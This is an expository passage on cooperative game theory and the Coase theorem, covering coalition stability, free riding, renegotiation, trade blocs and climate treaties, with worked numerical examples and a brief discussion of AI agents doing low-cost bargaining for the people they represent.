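Hafalir proposes a stronger condition, similar to convexity in mathematics. It requires roughly that agents gain more from joining together when the group they form is larger. Here, the value of all three agents together, plus the value of B when everyone is apart, must be at least the value of A and B together plus the value of B and C together. In the table, 11 + 4 = 15 is less than 9 + 9 = 18, so the condition fails. It would hold if all three together could earn at least 14. Hafalir proves that this condition always makes the full agreement efficient and that a suitably defined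 core is then not empty.

*On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities* (Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues, 2021) gives another condition that is enough to make the full agreement efficient. A merger must be worth at least as much as its parts, even if each part is valued under a different division of the remaining agents. For example, if one of three agents is worth 4 when all are apart, and the other two are worth 9 when they are together, the full agreement must be worth at least 13, even though these two values could never occur at the same time.

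A simpler reason to expect the full agreement to be efficient is that its members can copy what they would have done under any other division, as long as they can still choose any actions they could have chosen separately. Copying would give them the same total surplus as that division, so the best full agreement cannot do worse. The three agents in the table could agree to each act exactly as they would alone, and they would earn 12 instead of 11.

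This argument works only for an agreement that includes everyone, because outsiders may respond to a smaller merger, as the third firm did by expanding after its two rivals merged.

Hafalir's problem can therefore arise only if forming the full agreement changes what the agents can do or what it costs them to do it. A government that includes every party may achieve less than a smaller coalition because it has to compromise on everything. Negotiating and monitoring an agreement among many agents also takes time and money. In the shared computing system, adding the fourth group to an agreement of three raises total surplus by 12. If including that group cost more than 12, leaving it out would be more efficient.

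## Can free negotiation between subgroups restore efficiency?

Subgroups that harm one another could also negotiate. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that parties in this position would reach an efficient outcome if negotiating cost nothing. If an activity harms someone by more than it benefits the party carrying it out, the victim can pay that party to stop, and both will be better off. If the harm is smaller than the benefit, the victim cannot offer enough, and the activity continues, which is the efficient outcome.

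This argument, now known as the Coase theorem, assumes that the parties know one another's payoffs, can pay one another and can sign binding agreements. It also assumes that the law settles who has the right to do what, and that there are no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the result. Medema (2020) surveys sixty years of debate over the theorem.

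Coase argued that who holds the legal right affects who pays but not what happens. Take the earlier case where each unit of A's activity costs B 8 and B does not affect A. If A is free to choose its level, B would pay A between 16 and 32 to cut it from 6 to 2. If B may instead forbid A to run at all, A would gain 20 by running at level 2 and B would lose 16, so A would pay B between 16 and 20 for permission to run at that same level.

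### The case for AI bargainers

Most externalities affect many people, each only slightly, and negotiating with all of them would cost more than the harm. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is collapsing these costs and expects agents to negotiate and verify deals cheaply for the people they represent. *The Coasean Singularity*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, points out that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance for almost nothing. An agent can also hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. Shahidi and colleagues still warn that externalities may make markets full of agents inefficient, and they do not conclude that bargaining will take care of these externalities.

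*Coasean Bargaining at Scale* presents the strongest version of the optimistic view. Its author, Krier, works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail. If a child has asthma, the family's agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use their street. A delivery company's agent then either pays the residents or chooses another route. If a neighbor in labor needs to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero. A factory that wants to pollute more might face the agents of 10,000 residents, who could instantly form a bargaining group and name a single price.

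Krier also answers the usual objections. One homeowner might demand an absurd sum to approve a building project, so Krier proposes that the owners join a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines these figures into one offer to the developer. Owners who exaggerate risk losing the deal, and those who habitually name extreme prices pay a fee based on the price they claim. But if all owners receive the same price and all must accept it, the owner with the highest minimum sets it and can still gain by exaggerating. Automatic escrow and reputation systems, backed by the courts, would enforce small deals. Krier leaves the choice of starting rights to democratic politics, and he accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen.

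Much of this argument is persuasive. A truck's fumes may cost each household only a few cents, which is too little for people to negotiate over. If agents could settle the matter for a fraction of a cent, they would capture gains that people now forgo. But the argument holds only if the affected parties also reach one efficient agreement once negotiation is free, and whether they do depends on how many of them there are.

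### Why two parties succeed

With two parties, full information and binding agreements, Coase's conclusion holds. Take the two groups that share the computing system and harm each other at *c* = 8. Each gets −12 if their talks fail and 4 if both run at level 2. If they draft an agreement that gives both more than −12 but is still inefficient, another agreement would help one and hurt neither, and either group can propose it. Neither has anyone else to deal with, so the groups have no reason to stop at an inefficient agreement.

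The two parties also need to expect the same outcome if the talks fail. In an example from their 1997 paper, Ray and Vohra suppose that a breakdown could lead to payoffs of either (5, 1) or (1, 5). If each party expects the result that gives it 5, each will reject any agreement that gives it less, and there may be no agreement that gives both 5. Ray and Vohra don't count this as a serious failure of the theorem, because it depends on both parties being optimistic.

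### Rooms that can split but never merge

Ray and Vohra wrote their 1997 paper partly to challenge the common belief that binding agreements and full information guarantee efficiency. In their model, people negotiate in separate rooms, and the agreement in each room is efficient for the people in it. A subgroup that leaves for its own room can never come back or join people from another room.

A subgroup considering leaving cannot assume that either its own members or those it leaves behind will stay together. The final division must be one that no further subgroup wants to leave, and Ray and Vohra find such divisions by starting with everyone alone and working up to larger groups. If a departure requires several subgroups to leave, the others must also have a reason to go. This means that if some of them stayed, the resulting division would be unstable, and at least one of them would then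 want to leave. A plan for the whole group is a binding agreement only if no subgroup can gain from a departure that meets these conditions.

A market with five identical firms shows how this works. As in the earlier merger example, production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the total quantity.

| Groups | Profit of each firm in a group | Profit of each firm alone |
|---|---|---|
| All five together | 0.050 | – |
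| Four together, one alone | 0.028 | 0.111 |
| Two pairs, one alone | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| One pair, three alone | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| All alone | – | 0.028 |

Suppose one firm leaves the cartel of five. It would earn 0.111 if the other four stayed together, but they would do better as two pairs. The pairs are stable. If a member of one pair left, the other pair would split up too, because its members would earn only 0.020 each if they stayed together. All five firms would then be alone and earn 0.028 each, less than the 0.031 each paired firm earns. The firm that left the cartel can therefore expect to earn 0.063, more than its 0.050 share of the cartel's profit. The cartel fails, and the firms' total profit drops from 0.25 to about 0.19.

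With four firms, the cartel survives because a firm that left would set off departures that ended with every firm alone, and it would earn 0.040 instead of 0.063. Ray and Vohra worked through markets of up to nine firms and found that an efficient agreement exists with 2, 3, 4 or 9 firms but not with 5, 6, 7 or 8. Whether this pattern continues in larger markets is an open question. As before, efficiency counts only the firms' profits, so it leaves out buyers, who gain when the cartel of five fails because the price falls from 1/2 to 1/4.

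The failure also occurs outside cartels. Ray and Vohra prove that, for any number of players from three up, each with at least three actions, there are games in which every binding agreement is inefficient. The problem persists under small changes to the payoffs. In their example, three players get 2.6 each if they all act alone. If two cooperate, they get 2.7 each and the third gets 3.7. No joint plan gives all three players 3.7, so under any plan, somebody gains by leaving. The other two then stay together, because separating would reduce their payoffs from 2.7 to 2.6 each.

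The outcome (3.7, 2.7, 2.7) is inefficient even if payments are impossible, since a different choice of actions would make all three players better off. The players cannot agree on those actions because they are now in separate rooms. Ray and Vohra acknowledge that real parties might reopen the talks at this point, but one of the other players might then object to the new agreement, and Ray and Vohra's model does not cover what would follow.

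### Staying out of a public good

A public good benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing to it. In their survey, Ray and Vohra use an example in which three players get 12 each if they all cooperate and 6 each if none do. If one stays out while the other two cooperate, the one outside gets 16 and the other two get 7 each. Those two keep cooperating because 7 is better than 6. A player who understands this stays out, and total surplus falls from 36 to 30.

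Payments between the members cannot keep all three in the full agreement. Each could get 16 by being the one who stays out, so the agreement would need 48 to match this for everyone, but it yields only 36. The outcome (16, 7, 7) is inefficient only if payments are possible, because the three could then share the 36 as, for example, 18, 9 and 9, and all be better off.

*Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (Ray and Vohra, 2001) applies the same idea to identical regions that share the benefits of pollution control. A region that does *z* units of control pays *z*²/2, and every region gains *z*. Regions take turns proposing groups, and a region that refuses an invitation makes the next proposal. A group forms if every invited region accepts, and it cannot change afterward.

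In a group of *s* regions, it is best for each region to control *s* units, because every unit benefits all *s* members. Each region therefore gets the sum of the squares of all the group sizes, minus half the square of its own group's size. If four regions all join one agreement, for example, each gets 16 − 8 = 8. If one stays out and the other three form a group, the outsider gets 1 + 9 − 0.5 = 9.5.

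| Number of regions | Payoff of each if all agree | Payoff of one that stays out, after the others regroup | Do all agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Yes, if ties favor the larger group |
| 4 | 8 | 9.5 | No |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 6 | 18 | 25.5 | No |

With five regions, an outsider would get 16.5 if the other four formed one group. But four regions never all agree, so one of them would stay out too. The first outsider would then get only 10.5, so it prefers the full agreement. All the regions agree when there are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 of them, but not at the sizes in between. Adding one more party can therefore restore efficiency or destroy it, and predicting which requires working out how the others would regroup if one stayed out.

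Ray and Vohra also prove that the loss is limited. If the regions expected a terrible outcome, one of them would propose the full agreement and the rest would accept. With 100 regions there can be at most seven groups, and with 1,000 at most ten. Total surplus always exceeds the most that half as many regions could achieve. This guarantee is fairly weak, because with these costs the greatest possible surplus grows with the cube of the number of regions, so half as many could achieve only an eighth as much. With four regions, the actual loss is modest, as total surplus falls from 32 to 26.

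Before any group has formed, the other three regions cannot use a bribe to bring in the one that wants to stay out, because all four are in the same position. Each could demand 9.5, which adds up to 38, but the full agreement yields only 32. A bribe could work after one region has committed itself to staying out, provided that it was still willing to negotiate.

### The wrong group forms first

Negotiations can also go wrong for reasons other than free riding. In another example from the survey, six players form groups one after another, and the player who proposes a group keeps everything the group earns.

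| Sizes of the groups | Value of each group | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 5, 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 7 |
| Any other division | 0 for every group | 0 |

Two groups of three would give the highest total surplus, 8. But if the first proposer forms a group of three, the next can earn 5 by forming a pair, instead of 4 by forming another group of three. The first proposer would then get only 2, so it does better by forming a pair. The next proposer also forms a pair, because a group of three would now be worth only 2, and the last two players remain alone. The first proposer ends up with 3, and total surplus is 7. This happens even though everyone has full information and each proposer forms the best group available to it.

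Negotiation can also fail without any externality if proposers have to share what their groups earn. Suppose three agents can earn 12 together, any two can earn 10, and one alone earns nothing. If groups must divide their earnings equally, a proposer gets 4 in the group of three but 5 in a pair. The proposer therefore leaves the third agent out, and the three earn 10 in total instead of 12.

If the proposer could keep everything, it would choose the group of three and earn 12, which would be efficient but very unequal. In an intermediate case, the proposer would have to divide a fraction of the earnings equally among all the members, including itself, and could keep the rest. With these numbers, it chooses the efficient group only if that fraction is at most two-thirds.

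Many kinds of bargaining force proposers to share. If an agent that rejects an offer may get to make the next one, proposers must offer enough to prevent a rejection. Ray and Vohra show in their survey that, when agents are patient and there are no externalities, the full agreement can form immediately, whoever proposes first, only if no smaller group earns more per member. This example fails that condition, because a pair earns 5 per member and the full group only 4.

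### When every agreement invites a better offer

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen raised a related objection in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* (1981). In their example, pollution from factories A and B harms a third business, C. If each acts alone, A earns 3,000, B earns 8,000 and C earns 24,000.

| Who agrees | Joint profit | Gain over acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 15,000 | 4,000 |
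| A and C | 31,000 | 4,000 |
| B and C | 36,000 | 4,000 |
| All three | 40,000 | 5,000 |

It would be best if both factories closed and C paid them out of its higher profit. But the three businesses cannot share the gain of 5,000 in a way that satisfies every pair, so the core is empty. If they split it equally, any two have about 3,333 between them and could get 4,000 by making their own deal. The business they leave out can then offer one of them more, and the bargaining might never settle, even though bargaining is free.

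The outcome also depends on who holds the right to decide. If C could forbid the pollution, it would do so and earn 40,000 by itself, and no other deal could disturb this. In this example, the outcome is stable and efficient only if C holds that right. Coase's argument, however, implies that the starting rights should not affect efficiency, and Krier similarly writes that bargaining works whoever starts with the rights.

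Coase replied in 1981 that a world without transaction costs is of little interest in itself, and suggested that the problem would disappear in the real world, where negotiating is costly. *Transaction Costs can Encourage Coasean Bargaining* (Robson, 2012) gives some support to this idea. It shows that with three parties and no transaction costs, the Coase theorem fails exactly when the core is empty, and that the problem is equivalent to a game in which any two of three players can form a majority.

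Negotiation costs can help keep all three businesses in one agreement by making it less attractive for a pair to break away. Suppose every agreement costs 2,000 to negotiate, however many parties sign it. After that cost, a pair gains 2,000 and all three together gain 3,000. An equal split then gives each business 1,000, and no pair can do better by leaving. If AI agents reduced the cost to zero, this agreement would become unstable.

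But an agreement among three parties may well cost more than one between two. If a deal between two cost 1,000 and a deal among all three cost 2,000, the gains would be 3,000 for each pair and 3,000 for all three together, which makes the full agreement harder to sustain than before. Aivazian and Callen argued more generally in a later paper that transaction costs can make the problem worse. In that case, cheaper negotiation would help, especially if it lowered the cost of large agreements most.

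Guzzini and Palestrini (2009), in *The empty core in the Coase theorem*, accept Aivazian and Callen's analysis but argue that endless bargaining could damage the parties' reputations, which may lead them to stop. Penalty clauses could also end the bargaining. If all three businesses have signed an equal split and each owes 400 for leaving, a pair that breaks away gains about 667 but pays 800 in penalties. However, a pair that signs first could use a similar clause to exclude the third business.

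### Farsighted parties and stricter rules

In the rooms model, nobody who leaves can return. Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Licun Xue (2007) removed this restriction and reached a result more favorable to Coase, which Ray and Vohra report in the survey. Farsighted parties can sustain the full agreement if it is efficient, everyone prefers it to acting alone, and every division in between includes a group of two or more with at least one member who would be better off in the full agreement.

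The reason is much the same as in Chander's argument for the four computing groups. In the example with payoffs of 12, 16, 7 and 6, one of the two players left behind can stop cooperating with the other. All three players then get 6 and want to sign the full agreement again.

The conditions hold for many public goods and for identical firms that compete in quantities, including the five-firm market. They do not hold in the six-player example, where an agreement among all six is worth nothing. Even when the conditions hold, the result shows only that the full agreement can last. In the three-player example, the division in which one player stays out and gets 16 is also stable under Diamantoudi and Xue's definition.

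The result also does not account for what the players earn along the way. Ray and Vohra consider a version in which agreements last for one period at a time. A player who leaves gets 16, then 6, then 12 again, instead of 12 throughout. Leaving is not worthwhile if the player values the next period at more than two-thirds of the present one. But if the player who leaves first gets 19 instead of 16, leaving is always worthwhile. Diamantoudi and Xue's conditions still hold, yet the players cycle endlessly between full agreement, partial agreement and none. Their average payoff is about 9.67, compared with 12 under full agreement.

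Different bargaining rules can also help. Ray and Vohra describe a procedure by Licun Xue and Lei Zhang (2011) in which all players bid at the same time on every possible change to the groups, and the change with the highest total bid takes place. Players can therefore bid against a deal that would harm them even if they are not part of it. At least one equilibrium of this procedure is efficient. Other procedures achieve efficiency by requiring every proposal to include all players who are still available. These rules work partly by limiting the freedom that Coase's argument assumes, since a few parties can no longer make a deal without regard to the rest.

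### What cheaper negotiation would change

AI agents could remove the obstacles that keep people from negotiating at all. They could find the neighbors a truck disturbs, or arrange the three-way swap that pairs of traders miss. They would also make it practical to compensate thousands of people for tiny losses. If only high transaction costs prevent an efficient agreement, lowering them will be enough.

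The failures in this section arise even though negotiation is free, all the parties know the payoffs, and every agreement is certain to hold. A faster or cleverer negotiator would still get 16 by staying out and 12 by joining. Better predictions might make the outcome worse, because a player stays out when it foresees that the others will go ahead without it.

In Krier's example of the factory, the residents' incentive to join a bargaining group depends on who holds the right to decide about the pollution. If the factory needs the residents' permission, each of them has something to sell and a reason to join. If the factory has the right to pollute, the residents have to pay it to stop, and everyone who breathes the cleaner air benefits whether or not they paid. Each resident's agent, if it is loyal, will then try to leave the payment to the other 9,999, and being able to form a group instantly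 doesn't help if the residents would rather stay out of it.

Commitments that are reliable and easy to make could solve this problem or entrench it. If two agents could commit in advance to stop cooperating whenever the third stayed out, the third would join. But an agent that committed to staying out before the others committed could keep its advantage, as with the four computing groups.

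## Does it matter that local deals come before a global one?

Committing early can harm the whole group, but it can also help, as it might if the four computing groups commit to partners before they discuss the full agreement.

### Pairs that commit first

With *c* = 2, each of the four groups gets 9 in the full agreement, but a group that stays out gets 12 if the other three cooperate. Suppose A and B sign a pair agreement, C and D then sign another, and each agreement can end only if both partners consent. Each pair gains as soon as it signs. The first agreement raises A and B from 0 to 1 each. The second raises C and D from 4 to 5 each, and also raises A and B to 5.

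When the four groups discuss the full agreement, A can no longer get 12 by refusing to sign. It would still be B's partner, and C would still be D's, so A would stay at 5, whereas signing gives it 9. The other three groups face the same choice, so all four sign. The pair agreements have turned a negotiation among four parties into one between two, and two fully informed parties have no reason to stop at an inefficient agreement.

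This works only if the pair agreements remain the fallback. If they lapsed once everyone had signed, and any group could then leave on its own, A would do so and get 12. The groups must also be willing to pair up. If A refuses every partner, B, C and D do best as a group of three, and A still gets 12. The three could bring A in later, because that would raise total surplus from 24 to 36, but they would have to offer A more than 12.

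### Two sign, then admit a third

Early deals can also help when there are no externalities. In the earlier example, three agents can earn 12 together and any two can earn 10. A proposer who had to share equally chose a pair, which gives each partner 5. If deals are permanent, the third agent never joins.

Ray and Vohra explain in their survey how renegotiation changes this. A and B still sign first, but they can later admit C and share the additional 2. B needs A's consent to leave, so C cannot lure B away with a separate offer, and A and B can negotiate with C without risking their 5 each. If the three split the additional 2 equally, A and B get 5.67 each and C gets 0.67. The outcome is eventually efficient, but the agents lose 2 in every period before C joins, and C gets much less than the 4 it would get from an equal three-way split.

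*A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation* (Seidmann and Winter, 1998) is an early study of agents who renegotiate in steps like these. The agents can stop before they reach an efficient agreement. In an example from the survey, A and B can earn 1 together, C and D can earn 1 together, and all four can earn 3 together. The two pairs may form but never merge. Any agent that receives an offer to merge rejects it and demands the whole additional 1 for itself, so nobody gains by making an offer.

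This deadlock is fragile because an agent loses nothing by making an offer. If the others refuse, its pair agreement still holds. Ray and Vohra call an agent benign if it prefers others to do better whenever its own payoff is unaffected. Benign agents would keep making offers until the outcome was efficient. *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements* (Hyndman and Ray, 2007) proves that without externalities this kind of bargaining must settle on an efficient outcome. Assuming that people are benign is modest, since experiments have found that they sometimes give up part of their own payoff to make the outcome efficient. Developers could also give AI agents this preference without reducing the payoffs of the people they represent.

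### The failed partnership

When there are externalities, an existing deal can block a better one. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, describes three agents, any two of whom can form a partnership, though all three cannot.

| Partners | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| A and C | 5 | 0 | 5 |
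| B and C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose A and B became partners because they expected to earn more than they now do. Ending the partnership would immediately help all three agents, but B and C could then become partners, and A's payoff would fall to 0. If that happened one period later, A would get 6 once and then nothing, instead of 5 in every period. A would agree to this only if it valued the next period at less than a sixth of the present one. If A is patient, it therefore refuses to release B, and all three agents stay worse off than they would be with no deals.

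One remedy is a clause in which B and C promise not to become partners later. A can then release B safely, and each agent gets 6 from then on. Ray doubts that such a promise would always be enforceable. A would have given up its own contract with B, so it would need a court to stop B and C from signing a contract that does not involve A. No-compete clauses are similar, because they let a firm release an executive but bar the executive from joining a rival for some time.

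B and C could instead pay A to release B. B would gain 5 per period and C would gain 10, while A would lose only 5. But they would have to pay in advance, because A could not make them pay after releasing B. If A values each period at 95% of the one before, losing 5 every period is as bad for it as losing 100 at once, which is as much as B and C would earn together in five periods. Ray and Vohra point out that agents may not have that much money or be able to borrow it.

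The payment produces a total surplus of 20 per period, compared with 18 under the clause, because it lets B and C go on to form the most valuable partnership. The clause is therefore inefficient if agents can make large payments.

Three agents who started with no deals would avoid this failed partnership, because B and C would become partners at once. But in another of Ray's examples, agents who start with no deals can make a wasteful one out of fear.

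| Partners | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and C | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| B and C | 0 | 6 | 8 |

If C partnered with either A or B, the other would get nothing. A and B can protect themselves by signing with each other, although each loses 1 by doing so. Ray proves that if the agents are patient and respond only to the deals currently in force, there is always some chance that A and B sign and stay together permanently.

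With four agents, the outcome can be inefficient wherever they start. In Ray's example, each agent gets 5 if there are no deals and 4 if only A and B are partners. If only C and D are partners, they get 10 each and A and B get 0. If both pairs are partners, everyone gets 2. Once only A and B are partners, they will not separate to reach 5, because C and D would then become partners. A and B would partner again to raise their payoffs from 0 to 2, which would cut those of C and D to 2. C and D would then separate, returning everyone to 4. Agents who remember past behavior can avoid this, because C and D may choose not to become partners if they expect that to set off this sequence.

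### When payments make things worse

Payments fixed the failed partnership, but they can also give agents a reason to form bad ones. In *Dynamic Processes of Social and Economic Interactions*, Gomes and Jehiel (2004) study agents who can pay one another to change the current arrangement but cannot make promises about later periods.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, get 6 each when they work separately. Any two can become partners, but then they get 5 each and the third gets 0. If the agents can't pay each other, nobody would want such a partnership. If they can, A and B might form one and wait for C to offer them a payment to dissolve it.

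Dissolving the partnership would raise total surplus from 10 to 18. If each of the three agents is equally likely to make the next offer, and whoever makes it captures the whole gain of 8, each agent expects about 2.67 on top of its current payoff. That comes to 7.67 each for A and B, and 2.67 for C. If everyone expected the separate arrangement to last once they returned to it, A and B would gain by leaving it, as long as they valued the next period at more than three-eighths of the present one. The separate arrangement therefore cannot last among patient agents, even though it is best for the three as a group. Ray and Vohra compare the payments for dissolving the partnership to ransom.

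Gomes and Jehiel find the same problem among three legislators, any two of whom can change the current policy.

| Policy | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Payoff of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

All three legislators prefer policy 4 to every alternative. If they value the next session at less than 46% of the current one, they adopt policy 4 and keep it. If they value it at 90%, they rotate among the other three policies forever, because a majority can always strengthen its bargaining position by hurting the third legislator. Patience cuts the total payoff almost in half here, although it helped to sustain agreements in several earlier examples.

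Long-term contracts would prevent this, because the legislators could promise not to abandon policy 4. Gomes and Jehiel also find that short-term contracts are enough if the agent making an offer can threaten each agent that refuses with the worst available change. These threats stop working when the agents receiving the offer can coordinate their refusals.

They also prove that if agents can make payments and are patient enough, the starting arrangement doesn't affect the long-run outcome, whether or not that outcome is efficient. Early local deals still affect what agents earn along the way and who pays whom. Without payments, the starting arrangement can determine the long-run outcome. In the failed partnership, agents who start with the deal between A and B keep it, while agents who start with no deals end up with a partnership between B and C.

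### When renegotiation reaches efficiency

When agents can make upfront payments, the outcome depends on whose consent each change requires. Gomes and Jehiel look for an efficient arrangement where no agent ends up worse off if others move away from it, in one step or several, without that agent's consent. If such an arrangement exists, patient agents reach it from any starting point, no matter who tends to make the offers. Otherwise, the outcome can depend on who makes them.

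The separate arrangement in the ransom example fails this test because any two agents can hurt the third without its consent. Policy 4 fails for the same reason, but it would pass if abandoning it required all three votes. Gomes and Jehiel don't recommend unanimity as a general rule, since it can be very inefficient in other ways. Arrangements always pass the test when there are no externalities.

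Without upfront payments, renegotiation reaches efficiency if the full agreement can match what its members would earn under any other grouping, and if they can share its proceeds freely. This works because any further change needs everyone's consent once everyone has signed. The earlier argument that a full agreement can copy any other grouping therefore requires a stronger assumption when deals can change over time. Ray points out that members who agree to act separately must also agree that nobody may form a new partnership without the others' permission. A needed this same promise from B and C in the failed partnership.

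*Multilateral contracting with externalities* (Gomes, 2005) gives a related result for contracts that agents write and renegotiate over time. If the full agreement is efficient, the agents reach it in a finite number of rounds, and the loss from delay disappears as they become more patient. Otherwise, substantial losses can remain even when bargaining is almost frictionless.

### Regional and worldwide trade deals

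Economists have long argued about whether regional trade agreements help or hinder worldwide free trade. Jagdish Bhagwati, who feared they hinder it, coined the terms "building blocs" and "stumbling blocs" for the two possibilities. Aghion, Antràs and Helpman (2007), in *Negotiating free trade*, summarize the main positions. Lawrence Summers argued that partial liberalization is better than none and that a few large blocs can negotiate more easily than many countries. Richard Baldwin argued that deeper integration among some countries gives others a stronger reason to join. But Paul Krugman showed that, in some circumstances, welfare is lowest when the world is divided into two or three customs unions, whose members trade freely with one another and set common tariffs on outsiders.

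Aghion and colleagues model three countries, one of which leads the negotiations. The leader can make a joint offer to the other two, or sign with one and then approach the other. If the joint offer or the first separate offer fails, there are no deals. The leader pays each country just enough to make it accept.

This table shows three cases with made-up numbers. In all of them, each country gets 4 if there are no deals and 2 if the other two make a deal without it.

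| | Worldwide deal has the highest total | Two-country deal has the highest total | No deal has the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint payoff of two countries with a deal | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Joint payoff of all three with a deal | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| Leader's payoff if it signs with both at once | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Leader's payoff if it signs with one and stops | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Leader's payoff if it signs with one, then the other | 12 | 7 | 5 |

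When the worldwide deal has the highest total payoff, the order of deals affects only how the countries divide the gains. The leader signs with one country at a time because the last one would get only 2 if left out, so it will accept less than 4. Free trade would also result if the rules required all three to negotiate together. If being left out instead raised a country's payoff to 6, the leader would prefer to negotiate with both at once. Aghion and colleagues show that a regional deal can hurt or help the countries left out, because it can move world prices against them or in their favor.

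When the two-country deal has the highest total, it is a stumbling bloc. The leader stops after one partner and keeps 8. If regional deals were illegal, the leader would sign with both countries and keep 5, which is still better than 4.

When the combined payoff is highest without any deal, regional deals become a building bloc. The leader would lose by signing with both countries at once but gains by adding them one at a time. The resulting free trade lowers the combined payoff from 12 to 11, and the last country to join gets 2 instead of 4. A building bloc can therefore lead to a worldwide agreement that is inefficient by the negotiators' own measure. Aghion and colleagues find both kinds of bloc in examples where governments care only about producers' profits, so consumers may still gain from free trade.

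Their results also depend on the leader's bargaining power. If the leader can approach the second country after the first has refused, or cannot commit to what the first will receive, the followers can demand more. In these versions, negotiating with one country at a time can still block free trade, but it never makes free trade possible where joint negotiations would fail.

Theory thus allows for both outcomes. In *Regional Trade Agreements*, Freund and Ornelas (2009) likewise conclude that the main worries about regional deals are all legitimate in theory: that they will divert trade from better suppliers, stall tariff cuts for outsiders and undermine worldwide negotiations.

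The evidence on tariffs is mixed. VoxEU's *Regionalism worries* looks at Latin American countries that signed regional agreements from the early 1990s on. It compares industries in which members gave one another large preferences with other industries, and finds no clear evidence that the preferences led to higher tariffs on outsiders. But in Nuno Limão's earlier work on the United States, and his work with Baybars Karacaovali on the European Union, regional preferences seemed to hold back tariff cuts for outsiders.

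In a later review, *Preferential Trade Agreements*, Limão (2016) describes the effects on members' tariffs as modest and the increase in trade between members as substantial. He suggests that the conflicting results may reflect how high a country's tariffs were initially. Canada, which had fairly high tariffs, lowered them for outsiders after its free trade agreement with the United States.

These studies measure how members treat outsiders, which is easier to observe than whether regional deals prevented a worldwide one. Governments notified the world trade authorities of 203 regional agreements between 1958 and March 2004. The Doha round, the last major attempt at a worldwide agreement, had reached a stalemate by 2015, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Primer on regional trade agreements* (2024). Regional deals may have made governments less interested in the worldwide talks, or governments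 may have turned to regional deals because the worldwide talks were making little progress.

### Regional and worldwide climate treaties

In climate policy, outsiders usually gain from an agreement because they benefit from the members' emission cuts. The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that climate treaties would therefore include either many countries that promise little or a few that promise a lot. His model allows for only one treaty. In *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) find that two regional treaties can sustain cooperation among more countries than a single worldwide treaty can.

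The reasoning concerns punishments that countries would actually carry out. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country 4 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Each member of a treaty with *k* members then gets *k* − 4. If one member cheats, the others stop cutting for one round while the cheater makes amends by cutting alone, which gives each of the others 1. They will do this rather than forgive the cheater at once only if *k* − 4 is at most 1, so the treaty can have at most five members.

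A second treaty in another region can also have five members, because its cuts benefit the first region by the same amount whether or not that region is punishing someone. With ten countries cutting emissions instead of five, each member gets 6 instead of 1, and each outsider gets 10 instead of 5. This works if countries value the next round at least three-quarters as much as the present one.

The example assumes that every additional cut is equally valuable. If each cut is worth less than the one before, cuts under one treaty make cuts under another less valuable, and allowing more treaties may not reduce total emissions.

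VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model by Dritan Osmani and Richard Tol in which a second treaty helps noticeably when there are few countries but barely when there are many. In the model, a treaty is stable only if no member wants to leave or switch treaties and no outsider wants to join. The result is consistent with the example above, since going from five cooperating countries to ten matters much more in a world of 12 countries than in a world of 200. The column therefore suggests negotiating only with the 20 or so largest emitters. If the talks then broke down into two or three competing treaties, emissions would still fall.

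Regional treaties might also be a step toward a worldwide one. *Multilateral versus sequential negotiations over climate change* (Caparrós and Pereau, 2017) models a leading country that can negotiate with all the others together or add them gradually. Except in a few cases, every country in the model eventually joins, even when a worldwide agreement would be unstable if all the countries negotiated it together.

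All these climate results come from models. There have been only two major worldwide agreements on emissions, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, so there is little historical evidence for comparing the two approaches.

### Binding force, renegotiation and entry

The terms of local deals largely determine whether they help or hinder a wider one. In the four-group computing system, pair agreements that either partner can leave at will offer no protection, because A can still abandon everyone and get 12. Pair agreements that nobody can change keep each group at 5. The groups reach 9 only if the partners in each pair can change their agreement together but not separately.

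Renegotiation also helps in the earlier public-good example, where a free rider gets 16. The other two players can bring it back into the full agreement by ending their two-player agreement. The free rider can then leave again if agreements expire after each period, but it needs the others' consent if agreements last until all signatories agree to end them.

Countries may also be able to choose how long a treaty lasts. Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad (2016) show that this choice can support large, long-lasting climate treaties, because countries hesitate to invest in clean technology if they expect others to exploit that investment in the next negotiation.

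The right to join matters most when staying out leaves a party worse off. In the trade example, a country left out falls from 4 to 2, so it has a reason to accept an invitation. Aghion and colleagues note that a bloc that admits every country that asks is likely to grow until it covers the world. In the computing system, an open invitation does not attract a group that gets 12 outside and would get 9 inside.

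Guaranteed entry can also discourage agents from starting an agreement. In the example where two agents together earn 10 and three together earn 12, A and B get 5.67 each if they can set the terms on which C joins. If C has a right to join for an equal share, all three get 4. That is fairer to C, but if A and B each had to spend 4.5 to set up the partnership, they would no longer start it, and all three would get nothing.

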